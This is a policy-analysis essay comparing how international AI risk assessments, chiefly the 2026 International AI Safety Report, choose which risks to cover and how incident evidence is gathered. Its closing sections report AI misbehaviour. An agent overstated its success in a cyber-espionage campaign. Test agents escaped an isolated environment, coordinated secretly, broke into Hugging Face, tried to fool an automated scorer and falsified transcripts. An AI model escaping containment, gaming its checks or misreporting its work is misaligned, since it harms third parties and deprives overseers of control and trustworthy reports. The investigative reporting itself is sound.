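The 2026 Report covers only part of this chain. It has sections on manipulation, cyberattacks, biological weapons and jobs, but no longer on privacy or on bias, which accounts for much of the rights infringement in the scenario. An assessment with this scope might describe the cyberattack well and still misjudge the damage, which depends on how much trust and stability people have left. In EFSA's food-safety terms, the everyday harms raise society's susceptibility to the hazard.

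But Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, which shows that such a chain is conceivable without estimating how likely it is. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one, but says researchers need to test it with computer simulations. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that the world is now far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly around the world, but much weaker evidence that the world would be unable to recover.

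A more modest claim would still call the boundary into question. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) suggest in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that today's AI could change the danger from known sources of existential risk, though they accept that it could also help people deal with them. If everyday AI makes other disasters more likely or harder to contain, an assessment of disasters cannot leave it out altogether.

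The 2026 Report's section on loss of control is a small example of the problem. It deals with the "active" kind, in which a system undermines human control. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues also mention a "passive" kind, in which society comes to rely on AI so heavily that people no longer really make the decisions, and note that the section on autonomy partly covers similar scenarios. A reader interested in the passive kind therefore has to look under systemic risks, although the Report classes loss of control as a malfunction.

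Still, one report doesn't have to cover every risk just because risks interact. Kasirzadeh herself proposes dividing the work among a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, alongside central oversight of advanced AI. She objects to what she calls the "risk fragmentation problem", in which the different approaches to defining and classifying AI risks together leave blind spots where risks can build up unnoticed. Kasirzadeh later joined the writing group of the 2026 Report.

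### If AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a different reason to doubt that the frontier deserves special treatment. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but nobody treats as "akin to a separate species". They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it.

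Much of their case rests on AI's effects arriving gradually. If they are right, how hospitals, banks and schools use AI matters most, and they often use models that are no longer the best available, so the frontier seems an odd place to draw a line. Figures in the 2026 Report give this view some support. In the United States, reported use of AI ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. But Bengio and colleagues also report that Americans have taken up general-purpose AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet.

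The reply *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This seems logically right, because a technology that spreads slowly might still end up doing things no earlier one could.

Some frontier risks can also arise before a technology spreads. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were under evaluation at the time, so the breach didn't depend on wider adoption. The same could be true of biological weapons, where one group with access to a capable model might be enough to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on gradual change is more persuasive for jobs and human autonomy, which depend on how millions of people use AI.

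Their argument may also not apply to much of the 2026 Report. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as misinformation, deepfakes, job displacement and environmental damage. The Report counts deepfakes and job displacement as emerging risks but not environmental damage, so the debate about normal technology groups harms differently from the Report.

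Kapoor helped to write the 2026 Report, Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Kasirzadeh and Nelson also contributed. All four are prominent critics of the usual ways of dividing up AI risk. They may not agree with the Report's scope, but its contributors included people who knew the objections.

### Do future risks distract from present ones?

Many critics have the more practical worry that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is harming now. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

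The worry is partly empirical, and *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested it, with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May 2024, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June 2024, had 4,800 in the United States.

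Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

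Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose in the first study, by 0.18 points, though they should have fallen if the headlines were a distraction from those harms. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

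One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more cautious claim than their title makes.

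The experiments show how individuals respond to a few headlines in one sitting. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the results count against a simple version of the distraction claim, but notes that they do not settle how institutions set agendas, distribute funding and direct regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can make documented harms less visible.

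Evidence on institutions is harder to interpret. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of existential risk caused the investment and hype that critics blame on it. It suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased interest in AI, which led to both the investment and the worry. It grants that some distraction is possible if people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down present harms.

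The 2026 Report does not fit that description, since it covers fraud, sexual deepfakes and jobs. But narrowing its scope did shift expert attention, because its contributors stopped devoting sections to six subjects. No survey of newspaper readers can measure that shift. Whether those subjects lost attention overall depends on who else took them up.

### Depth and the division of labour

One argument for narrowing the report's scope is that experts with limited time can examine fewer subjects more closely. But the page counts give little sign that the remaining subjects gained the space the others gave up. The seven risk sections that were kept took up about 49 pages in the 2025 Report. The corresponding sections take up about 44 pages in the 2026 Report, and the new section on autonomy adds seven. Page counts are a crude measure, since one edition may fit more words on a page and a section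 can improve without getting longer. Each section of the 2026 Report also sets out gaps in the evidence and challenges for policymakers.

Experts might also choose different subjects if they had to pick only a few. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts were asked which three of 24 kinds of risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. The centralisation of power came second with 23.5%, and the 2026 Report has no section on it.

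The division of labour is a stronger argument. Governments gain little from two international bodies that summarise the same papers on privacy. An assessment that covers fewer subjects can also revisit them each year, which helps when capabilities change quickly. But the argument works only if the other body covers what the first one leaves out, does so in time and tells readers where to look.

The UN Panel has met the first condition for most of the dropped subjects, but hardly for copyright. It did not meet the second at the start, because it published nothing until five months after the 2026 Report. As for readers, Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) listed the environment among the new edition's subjects, although a footnote in the Report lists it among those left out. The article did mention that the 2025 Report covered discrimination in more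 detail. If a specialist publication missed part of the change, officials with less time to read probably will too.

The consequences may be greatest in the Global South. In his foreword to the 2026 Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that AI safety there is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness", and calls for fair access to computing power and data. Several of his concerns are closer to the dropped section on the global AI research divide than to anything that replaced it, though he does not object to the narrower scope. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia were among the countries that nominated advisers, so the Global South took part in the work, but advisers gave only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues also caution that the risks may take different forms in different countries and regions.

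Kasirzadeh discusses how everyday harms and frontier risks make each other worse, which is the hardest subject to assign to either body. The UN Panel is better placed to study it because its mandate covers both.

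## How an assessment chooses which risks to cover

The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel cover different risks partly because different people chose them under different instructions. A risk usually gets onto a list in one of five ways: the experts writing an assessment decide to include it, governments approve an outline that contains it, a larger group of experts ranks it highly, researchers find it in the existing literature, or it meets a legal definition.

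### The chair and writers decide

The International AI Safety Report lets its writers choose which risks to cover. Three months after the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the first edition. The chair had the final say on the scope, the wording and the choice of writers. The UN and the governments that had attended the summit nominated representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel, but it could only advise. If its members disagreed, the chair decided, and anyone who still objected could ask for their objection to be noted in a footnote or appendix.

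Ireland's representative recorded a dissent of this kind in the interim version, objecting that the report's general tone was too negative, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The paper grew out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School.

The arrangement for the 2026 Report was similar. Bengio and colleagues write that the chair has ultimate responsibility and the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content. Planning ran from February to July 2025. Outside specialists read early drafts, and the writers then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The 18 industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all develop the kind of model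 the Report assesses. The writers considered the comments and used them where they thought it appropriate.

In this kind of review, it is easier to correct a section than to add one. A reviewer can easily point out a study missing from a draft on cyberattacks, but one who thinks the report should cover copyright has to persuade the writers to start a new section when most of the work is done. Bengio's foreword doesn't name the people consulted about the narrower scope or give their arguments, so readers can't tell whether anyone argued for keeping privacy in the report.

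The UK government had also wanted reports to be "comprehensive of capabilities and risks" for whichever AI systems were in scope. The 2026 Report is narrower than that. This did not necessarily break the rules, which were due for review before any further report. But it gave the chair and writers a harder choice, because they now had to choose which risks to cover as well as which technology.

Expert discretion makes it quick to change which risks an assessment covers. The writers could add a section on human autonomy between one edition and the next without asking anyone's permission. But the list depends heavily on whom the chair appoints, and the appointees can easily overlook a risk that none of them studies.

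### Governments approve the outline

Governments have much more control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and the member governments negotiate and approve it before the authors start work. At the end, governments also approve the summary for policymakers line by line. According to Pouget and colleagues, the IPCC has 195 member states and the whole process usually takes five to seven years.

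In practice, an assessment covers a subject if governments can agree on it. A government that has helped to set the questions will find it harder to dismiss the answers, and countries with little research of their own can insist on subjects that matter to them. But governments may also keep out subjects they would rather not discuss, and they can't ask for a chapter on a risk that nobody has noticed yet. If governments had approved an outline for an AI assessment in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the authors might still have been working from it five years later.

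Other bodies give governments less power. In the equivalent body for biodiversity, member states help to decide the scope but usually review the summary less closely than IPCC members do. Governments can commission reports from the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation and comment on the drafts, but they don't approve the results. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the committee's arrangement would work as well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries, whereas AI changes quickly and is deeply entangled with economic and security interests.

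### Experts rank the risks

An assessment can also ask a larger group which risks matter most. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, did this with its Expert Group on AI Futures. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) records that the group met in September 2023 to discuss early results from a survey about AI's possible future benefits, risks and solutions. The group met under the Chatham House Rule, so participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

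The group's views, together with published research, went into the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024). The paper has ten priority risks, ten priority benefits and ten policy priorities. The risks include:

- increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation, disinformation and fraud that harm democracy
- concentration of power
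- incidents in critical systems
- worsening inequality and poverty

Three lists have exactly ten risks each, which suggests that they stopped at ten partly for presentation. The experts may have been almost as worried about the eleventh risk as about the tenth.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey of 272 experts, used a more formal procedure called the Delphi method. Experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own answers. This study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

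*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks 24 risks in two ways. For the first ranking, experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. For the second, every expert saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that worried them most.

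| Rank | Expected severity, from 1 to 5 | Share of experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Power centralisation (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Power centralisation (3.47) | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
| 5 | False information (3.44) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

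"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own behaviour. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race in which developers release unsafe systems. "Loss of consensus reality" refers to personalised misinformation that leaves people without shared facts.

The exact order by severity means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. Of the 272 experts, 163 claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency but only 34 in environmental harm, so comparing those two scores partly means comparing two different groups of people. Experts may also be especially worried about the risk they chose to study.

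The choice of risks also depends on the question experts are asked. The experts rated every risk a second time on the assumption that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Their average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was still above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. These figures are opinions rather than measured frequencies. Still, an assessment that prioritised risks likely to persist despite sensible precautions would have good reason to cover environmental harm and power centralisation, neither of which has a section in the 2026 Report.

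A ranking also depends on who takes part. Of the experts whose region is known, 79% were from North America or Europe and only two people were from Africa. At least six of the 2026 Report's writers, including two of its three chapter leads, also co-wrote the study. Many of the study's co-authors served on the study's expert panel. If the ranking and the Report agree on a risk, some of the same people may have contributed to both judgements.

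The experts could rank only the 24 risks they were given, which came from an earlier project that had collected risks from the literature.

### Researchers map the literature

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collects risks from documents that classify the risks of AI in general. To find these documents, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) retrieved more than 17,000 articles and used software that learned from their choices to help decide which to read. They selected 43 documents for the first version and have since added more on the advice of other experts. As of its fourth version, from December 2025, the Repository has 1,725 risks from 74 documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

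The researchers copied out each risk as it appeared in its source. To sort the risks, they started with an existing classification of risks from language models and changed its categories whenever a risk did not fit. This produced seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. A second classification records what causes each risk, whether anyone intends it, and whether it arises before or after a system's release.

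A risk is included if it already appears in a general classification of AI risks, rather than being chosen at a meeting, so the procedure is good at catching omissions. Slattery and colleagues found that the documents they reviewed covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains of AI risk, and the broadest covered 20. An assessment team could go through all 24 and explain each one it had left out.

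More than 75% of the documents discuss AI system safety, failures and limitations, and more than 75% discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% discuss the possible welfare of AI systems themselves. Most of the risks (62%) arise after a system's release, and 13% arise before it. Yet the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 acted as a group, during an evaluation rather than in use by a customer.

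These percentages do not rank the risks by importance. Teams that write classifications borrow from one another, so if five teams adapt the same list, its items count five times even though only one team thought of them. The categories also differ in breadth. Socioeconomic and environmental harm has six subdomains, from competition between developers to energy use, while misinformation has two, so a document has many more ways to touch on the first.

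The search rules also affect the counts. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that covered only one kind of risk or one industry, and those not in English. So a general framework that mentioned discrimination in one sentence could add to the count, while a detailed study of discrimination in hiring would not. The researchers also did not record how likely or severe the risks were.

For emerging risks, frequency may even be misleading. A danger that appears in most classifications is probably already familiar, while a new one may appear in only two because few people have had time to write about it. Slattery and colleagues therefore treat rarely covered subjects as gaps that later classifications might fill. However, the Repository omits any danger that no general classification mentions.

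### A legal definition decides

Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, a risk from a general-purpose AI model is systemic if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread on a large scale through the companies and products that use the model.

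The Act's definition of systemic risk is close to the 2026 Report's idea of a risk that arises at the frontier, but it has legal consequences. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs its chapter on safety and security must always consider four risks:

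- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning AI-assisted attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The developer must also look for other systemic risks. It starts with possible harms to health, safety, security, rights and society, and considers information about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents. It then examines the characteristics of each possible risk, such as how quickly the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and decides whether the risk meets the legal definition.

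Lawmakers set the test a risk must meet, but the developer decides much of what is covered. It can include privacy and discrimination as matters of fundamental rights, but only if the risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities, which is hard to show for harms that simpler models also cause. The developer also has a commercial reason not to find more risks, because it would then have to manage them. Regulators can challenge its judgement, but they know less about the model than the people who built it.

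### One broad assessment and one narrow one

Pouget and colleagues concluded in August 2024 that no single institution could cover many subjects, respond quickly and also win governments' support. A broad report would interest more countries, including those more worried about missing AI's benefits than about its dangers, but it would take longer to produce and give governments more to disagree about.

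One proposal is to produce two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with member states closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Governments might endorse the questions it covers but would otherwise have little influence over it. The two bodies would share experts and hold joint events, but each could publish without waiting for the other.

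Events have followed this plan in outline but not in detail. There are now two assessments, one broader than the other. Governments negotiated the UN Panel's terms in a process led by Costa Rica and Spain, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls "arduous". But when the United Nations (2026) released the Panel's preliminary report, it explained that the 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government. Scientists write the Panel's reports and publish them every year rather than every few years.

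Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN because they feared it would dilute the discussion of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The fear of dilution looks exaggerated so far, since the Panel chose loss of control for its first thematic brief. The concern about legitimacy is harder to judge, because governments can discuss the Panel's findings at the Global Dialogue but have not had to agree to them as they would in the IPCC.

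The narrow report is still annual and independent, but it doesn't have the permanent international host that Pouget and colleagues wanted. They considered the OECD, the International Science Council and a network of national AI safety institutes for the role. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat for the 2026 edition. The two bodies share experts, most obviously Bengio.

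The 2026 Report is also narrower than Pouget and colleagues' proposal required. They defined their narrow report by the technology it covers, so it could have included bias in advanced systems. Their argument for two assessments therefore does not, by itself, justify dropping bias from one of them.

### Emotional dependence on AI companions

Suppose a lonely man talks to an AI companion every evening, stops seeing his friends and becomes distressed when the company changes the AI's personality. How an assessment chooses risks largely determines whether it would cover his problem.

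The 2026 Report covers AI companions in its new section on human autonomy because Bengio and colleagues chose to include them. The definition of emerging risk hardly required this, since a companion app need not use a frontier model. A future team with the same discretion could just as easily drop the subject. If governments had to approve the outline, as they do in the IPCC, the subject would need enough support among them, and those with more urgent worries might prefer to use the pages for something else.

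The risks that most concern experts can differ from those they rate as most severe. The Delphi study places emotional dependence under "overreliance and unsafe use", which ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but 20th by severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers two possible explanations. Experts may have picked risks outside their expertise because those risks were prominent, or they may have cared about harms that the severity scale did not fully capture.

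The scale makes the second explanation plausible. Its ten kinds of harm include deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, but not loneliness or the loss of a friendship. If the man killed himself, his death would count as physical harm, but if he only withdrew from everyone he knew, an expert would struggle to classify the harm. A severity ranking can therefore put a common but less visible harm near the bottom partly because the scale has no category for it.

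The category is also too broad to show what the experts thought of companions. It includes people who trust a chatbot in a medical emergency as well as people who grow attached to one. Experts may also have put some companion harms in other categories. One expert, for example, mentioned sexual chatbots in a comment on toxic content. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless describes overreliance as an "emerging" risk and fraud as a "familiar" one, while the 2026 Report covers both as emerging risks.

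Literature mapping identifies emotional dependence as a risk, because Slattery and colleagues name it in their description of the same subdomain. An assessment team can use the mapping to avoid overlooking the risk, but not to estimate how many people it affects or how badly. The search would have excluded studies that deal only with AI companions, however good their evidence.

The man's case would be hardest to fit under the EU's definition of systemic risk. His dependence isn't one of the Code's four specified risks. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but it concerns strategically influencing large populations or powerful people, and his companion may simply be agreeable. A developer could still identify dependence as a threat to public health, especially if millions of people used its model in this way. It would then have to decide whether the harm was specific to the most advanced capabilities,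 since cheaper models can also provide companionship. Other parts of the AI Act might help him, such as the ban on systems that exploit certain people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. But the developer of the underlying model is the one that must assess systemic risks, and it may not be the company that sold him the companion.

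## Evidence from the world: incidents, investigations and statistics

Once an assessment covers a risk, its writers need to find out whether the risk has already hurt anyone. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen outside the laboratory, despite whatever protection the victims had at the time, but not how often it happens, whether it is becoming more common or how much of it would have happened without AI.

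In South Korea, a court sentenced a man to seven years in prison for defrauding two people of 377 million won with documents he had forged using AI. A few such cases are enough to show that AI-assisted fraud is real. The risk is now documented rather than emerging in the everyday sense of those words, although the 2026 Report still lists it as an emerging risk. Individual cases are much less useful for estimating how large the harm is.

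### How cases get into the databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document about a harm, and an editor checks whether it describes a specific event in which AI played a real part. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to leave an event out if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Each event they accept gets an incident ID, and editors file later articles about it under the same ID, so an event with 50 news stories counts as one incident.

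The database also includes near harms, but usually only if something other than the system's own safeguards prevented the damage. A case counts if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster using a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects that it is moving abnormally and shuts itself down. Editors record public allegations without judging whether they are true, which is why many titles contain the word "reportedly".

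The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software instead of editors to gather news articles and group those about the same event. An AI system then writes a summary and labels the event an incident if harm has occurred, or a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. In mid-November 2026, the monitor had about 19,000 incidents and hazards, while the IDs in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828.

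The OECD's larger number includes many things that most people wouldn't call incidents. The hazards it lists for one day in November include an Israeli company's new cruise missile, a German start-up's fundraising for military drone software, and a warning from a governor of the US Federal Reserve about jobs. Automated labelling can also accept weak evidence. The OECD monitor classed as an incident a claim that an AI model had replaced most of a company's software developers, even though the information is described as "unverified and anonymous" in the accompanying explanation.

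Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use language models to sort reports in the AI Incident Database into standard categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which they compared eight models with expert human reviewers. Consistent sorting would make the reports easier to compare, but the database would still lack incidents that nobody reported.

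### Why a rising count gives no rate

Both databases are growing quickly. The AI Incident Database added 101 incident IDs from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*). Atherton's next two roundups list 108 and 109 new IDs, and his roundup for May to July 2026 lists 148. The database had added about 210 more by mid-November. The OECD's total was about 17,048 when its newest entry dated from mid-September, and it rose by almost 2,000 in the next eight weeks.

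Harm from AI may be accelerating, but a rise in recorded incidents is not enough to show it. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of harmful events, multiplied by the share that become public, multiplied by the share of those that the database includes. Suppose 1,000 people a year suffer AI-related harm, and journalists report 2% of the cases one year and 4% the next. A database that includes every reported case would record 20 cases in the first year and 40 in the second, although the number of people harmed stayed the same.

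The share of incidents that the database records depends partly on what its editors look for. Reports of fake political videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards through older coverage. About 15 of the 148 incident IDs in that roundup, or a tenth, concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Editors also add events from earlier years, so Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that its figures may differ from the database's latest ones, even for years long past.

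A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of people who used a system. If reported chatbot failures double while conversations triple, the average conversation has become less likely to lead to a reported failure. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this share isn't a safety rate, because a busy month of product launches would lower it even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

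Atherton and McGregor expect English-language reporting, wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented in their database. Harms inside private organisations and harms to marginalised groups are probably underrepresented. They caution that a lack of records from a country is not evidence that it has had no incidents.

### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

Bengio and colleagues describe harms from AI-generated sexual imagery and fraud as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are "remains limited". For example, the AI Incident Database added 27 incident IDs on scams and impersonation and 12 on synthetic sexual imagery between May and July 2026. These counts don't show that fraud is about twice as common, because victims of synthetic sexual imagery, such as a teenager whose fake nude is circulating at school, have good reasons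 not to talk to journalists.

Each case counts as one incident, though the cases also differ greatly in size. One of the 12 concerns a student in Texas who reportedly posted a fake nude of a classmate, and another a man in New Jersey accused of publishing hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. Among the scams, one ID covers a couple in Florida who received a demand for vet's fees and a fake picture of their missing puppy. A later ID covers a ring in Taiwan that, according to prosecutors there, used voice-cloning software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least US$28 million.

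Individual cases can still show who the victims are, which tools the perpetrators use and how institutions respond. When New York authorities shut down 12 deepfake pornography sites in September 2026, they confirmed that people were distributing this material through dedicated websites, but the case did not show how many similar sites remained.

To measure how common the harm is, researchers have to survey people instead of collecting news reports. No archive of cases could record as many victims as the UN Panel's estimate of 1.2 million children in 11 countries. A representative survey can include children who never told anyone, though it will miss those who don't know that a fake exists or are too ashamed to say so.

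Fraud is harder to measure because victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. A mother who gets a call from someone who sounds like her daughter can describe what she heard, but unless the police find the software, nobody may ever know whether the voice was cloned or someone was imitating her. Even perfect records of AI-assisted fraud would not show how much fraud AI had caused, because con artists were impersonating relatives long before they could clone voices, and some of the victims would have lost their money anyway.

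### When the developer is the main witness

The victim of a cyberattack may see the damage without knowing whether the attacker used AI, but the company that runs the model can see the attacker's requests. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on AI companies' security analyses when they report that state-associated groups are using AI in their operations.

The best-known of these analyses is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. Claude sometimes overstated its success, for example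 by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

Anthropic was well placed to know what its model had done. But it did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that security teams normally share, so outsiders could not check the estimate or the attribution to China. They also could not judge whether the group would have done just as well with ordinary hacking tools.

Admitting that spies have used its product is embarrassing for Anthropic, so the company is unlikely to have invented the campaign. But the account also advertises how capable the product is and how closely the company watches for abuse. It is therefore good evidence that the campaign took place and weaker evidence for the 80 to 90% figure. It also can't show how common such campaigns are, because no developer is watching attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

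### Three accounts of one intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the victim, the developer and an outside team all published accounts. The first, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July and reported an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) called this one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack rather than helping a human attacker.

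eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that Hugging Face could study what the agents had done on its own servers but had not determined which model powered them. The summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July, does not name the model either and refers only to "an autonomous AI agent".

The agents were OpenAI's, although the company did not realise this at first. According to its technical report, OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They got out on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. It had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find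 out whether the breach had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI could also trace the problem back further than anyone else, to May, when its agents began leaving one another messages, which nobody had intended. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

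The outside team consisted of two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

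The investigation also corrected the public account of why the agents broke in. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that they did it to steal the solutions to a test. METR found that they already had a way to produce the answers. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that it would accept their cheating. An agent that tries to fool whatever is checking its work poses a different problem from one that steals answers. However, Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

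| Account | Main evidence | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Traces on its own servers | Which model was responsible |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Its own logs and staff, from May onwards | Whether outsiders would judge its safeguards and response as it did |
| METR and Redwood, 26 August | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, nearly all from 7 to 13 July | Safeguards, the extent of the breach and OpenAI's response |

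The outside team took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job. OpenAI drew on their findings for its report, so agreement between the two accounts does not count as independent confirmation.

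The evidence included so much text that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated also contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asks for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, and for legislation to compel companies that refuse. Outsiders can currently investigate only if the developer invites them.

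Together, the three accounts show that AI agents can break into another company's systems without being told to. They show much less about the products people use, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test and most of the activity came from a research model it did not intend to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, but the outside team did not examine that claim.

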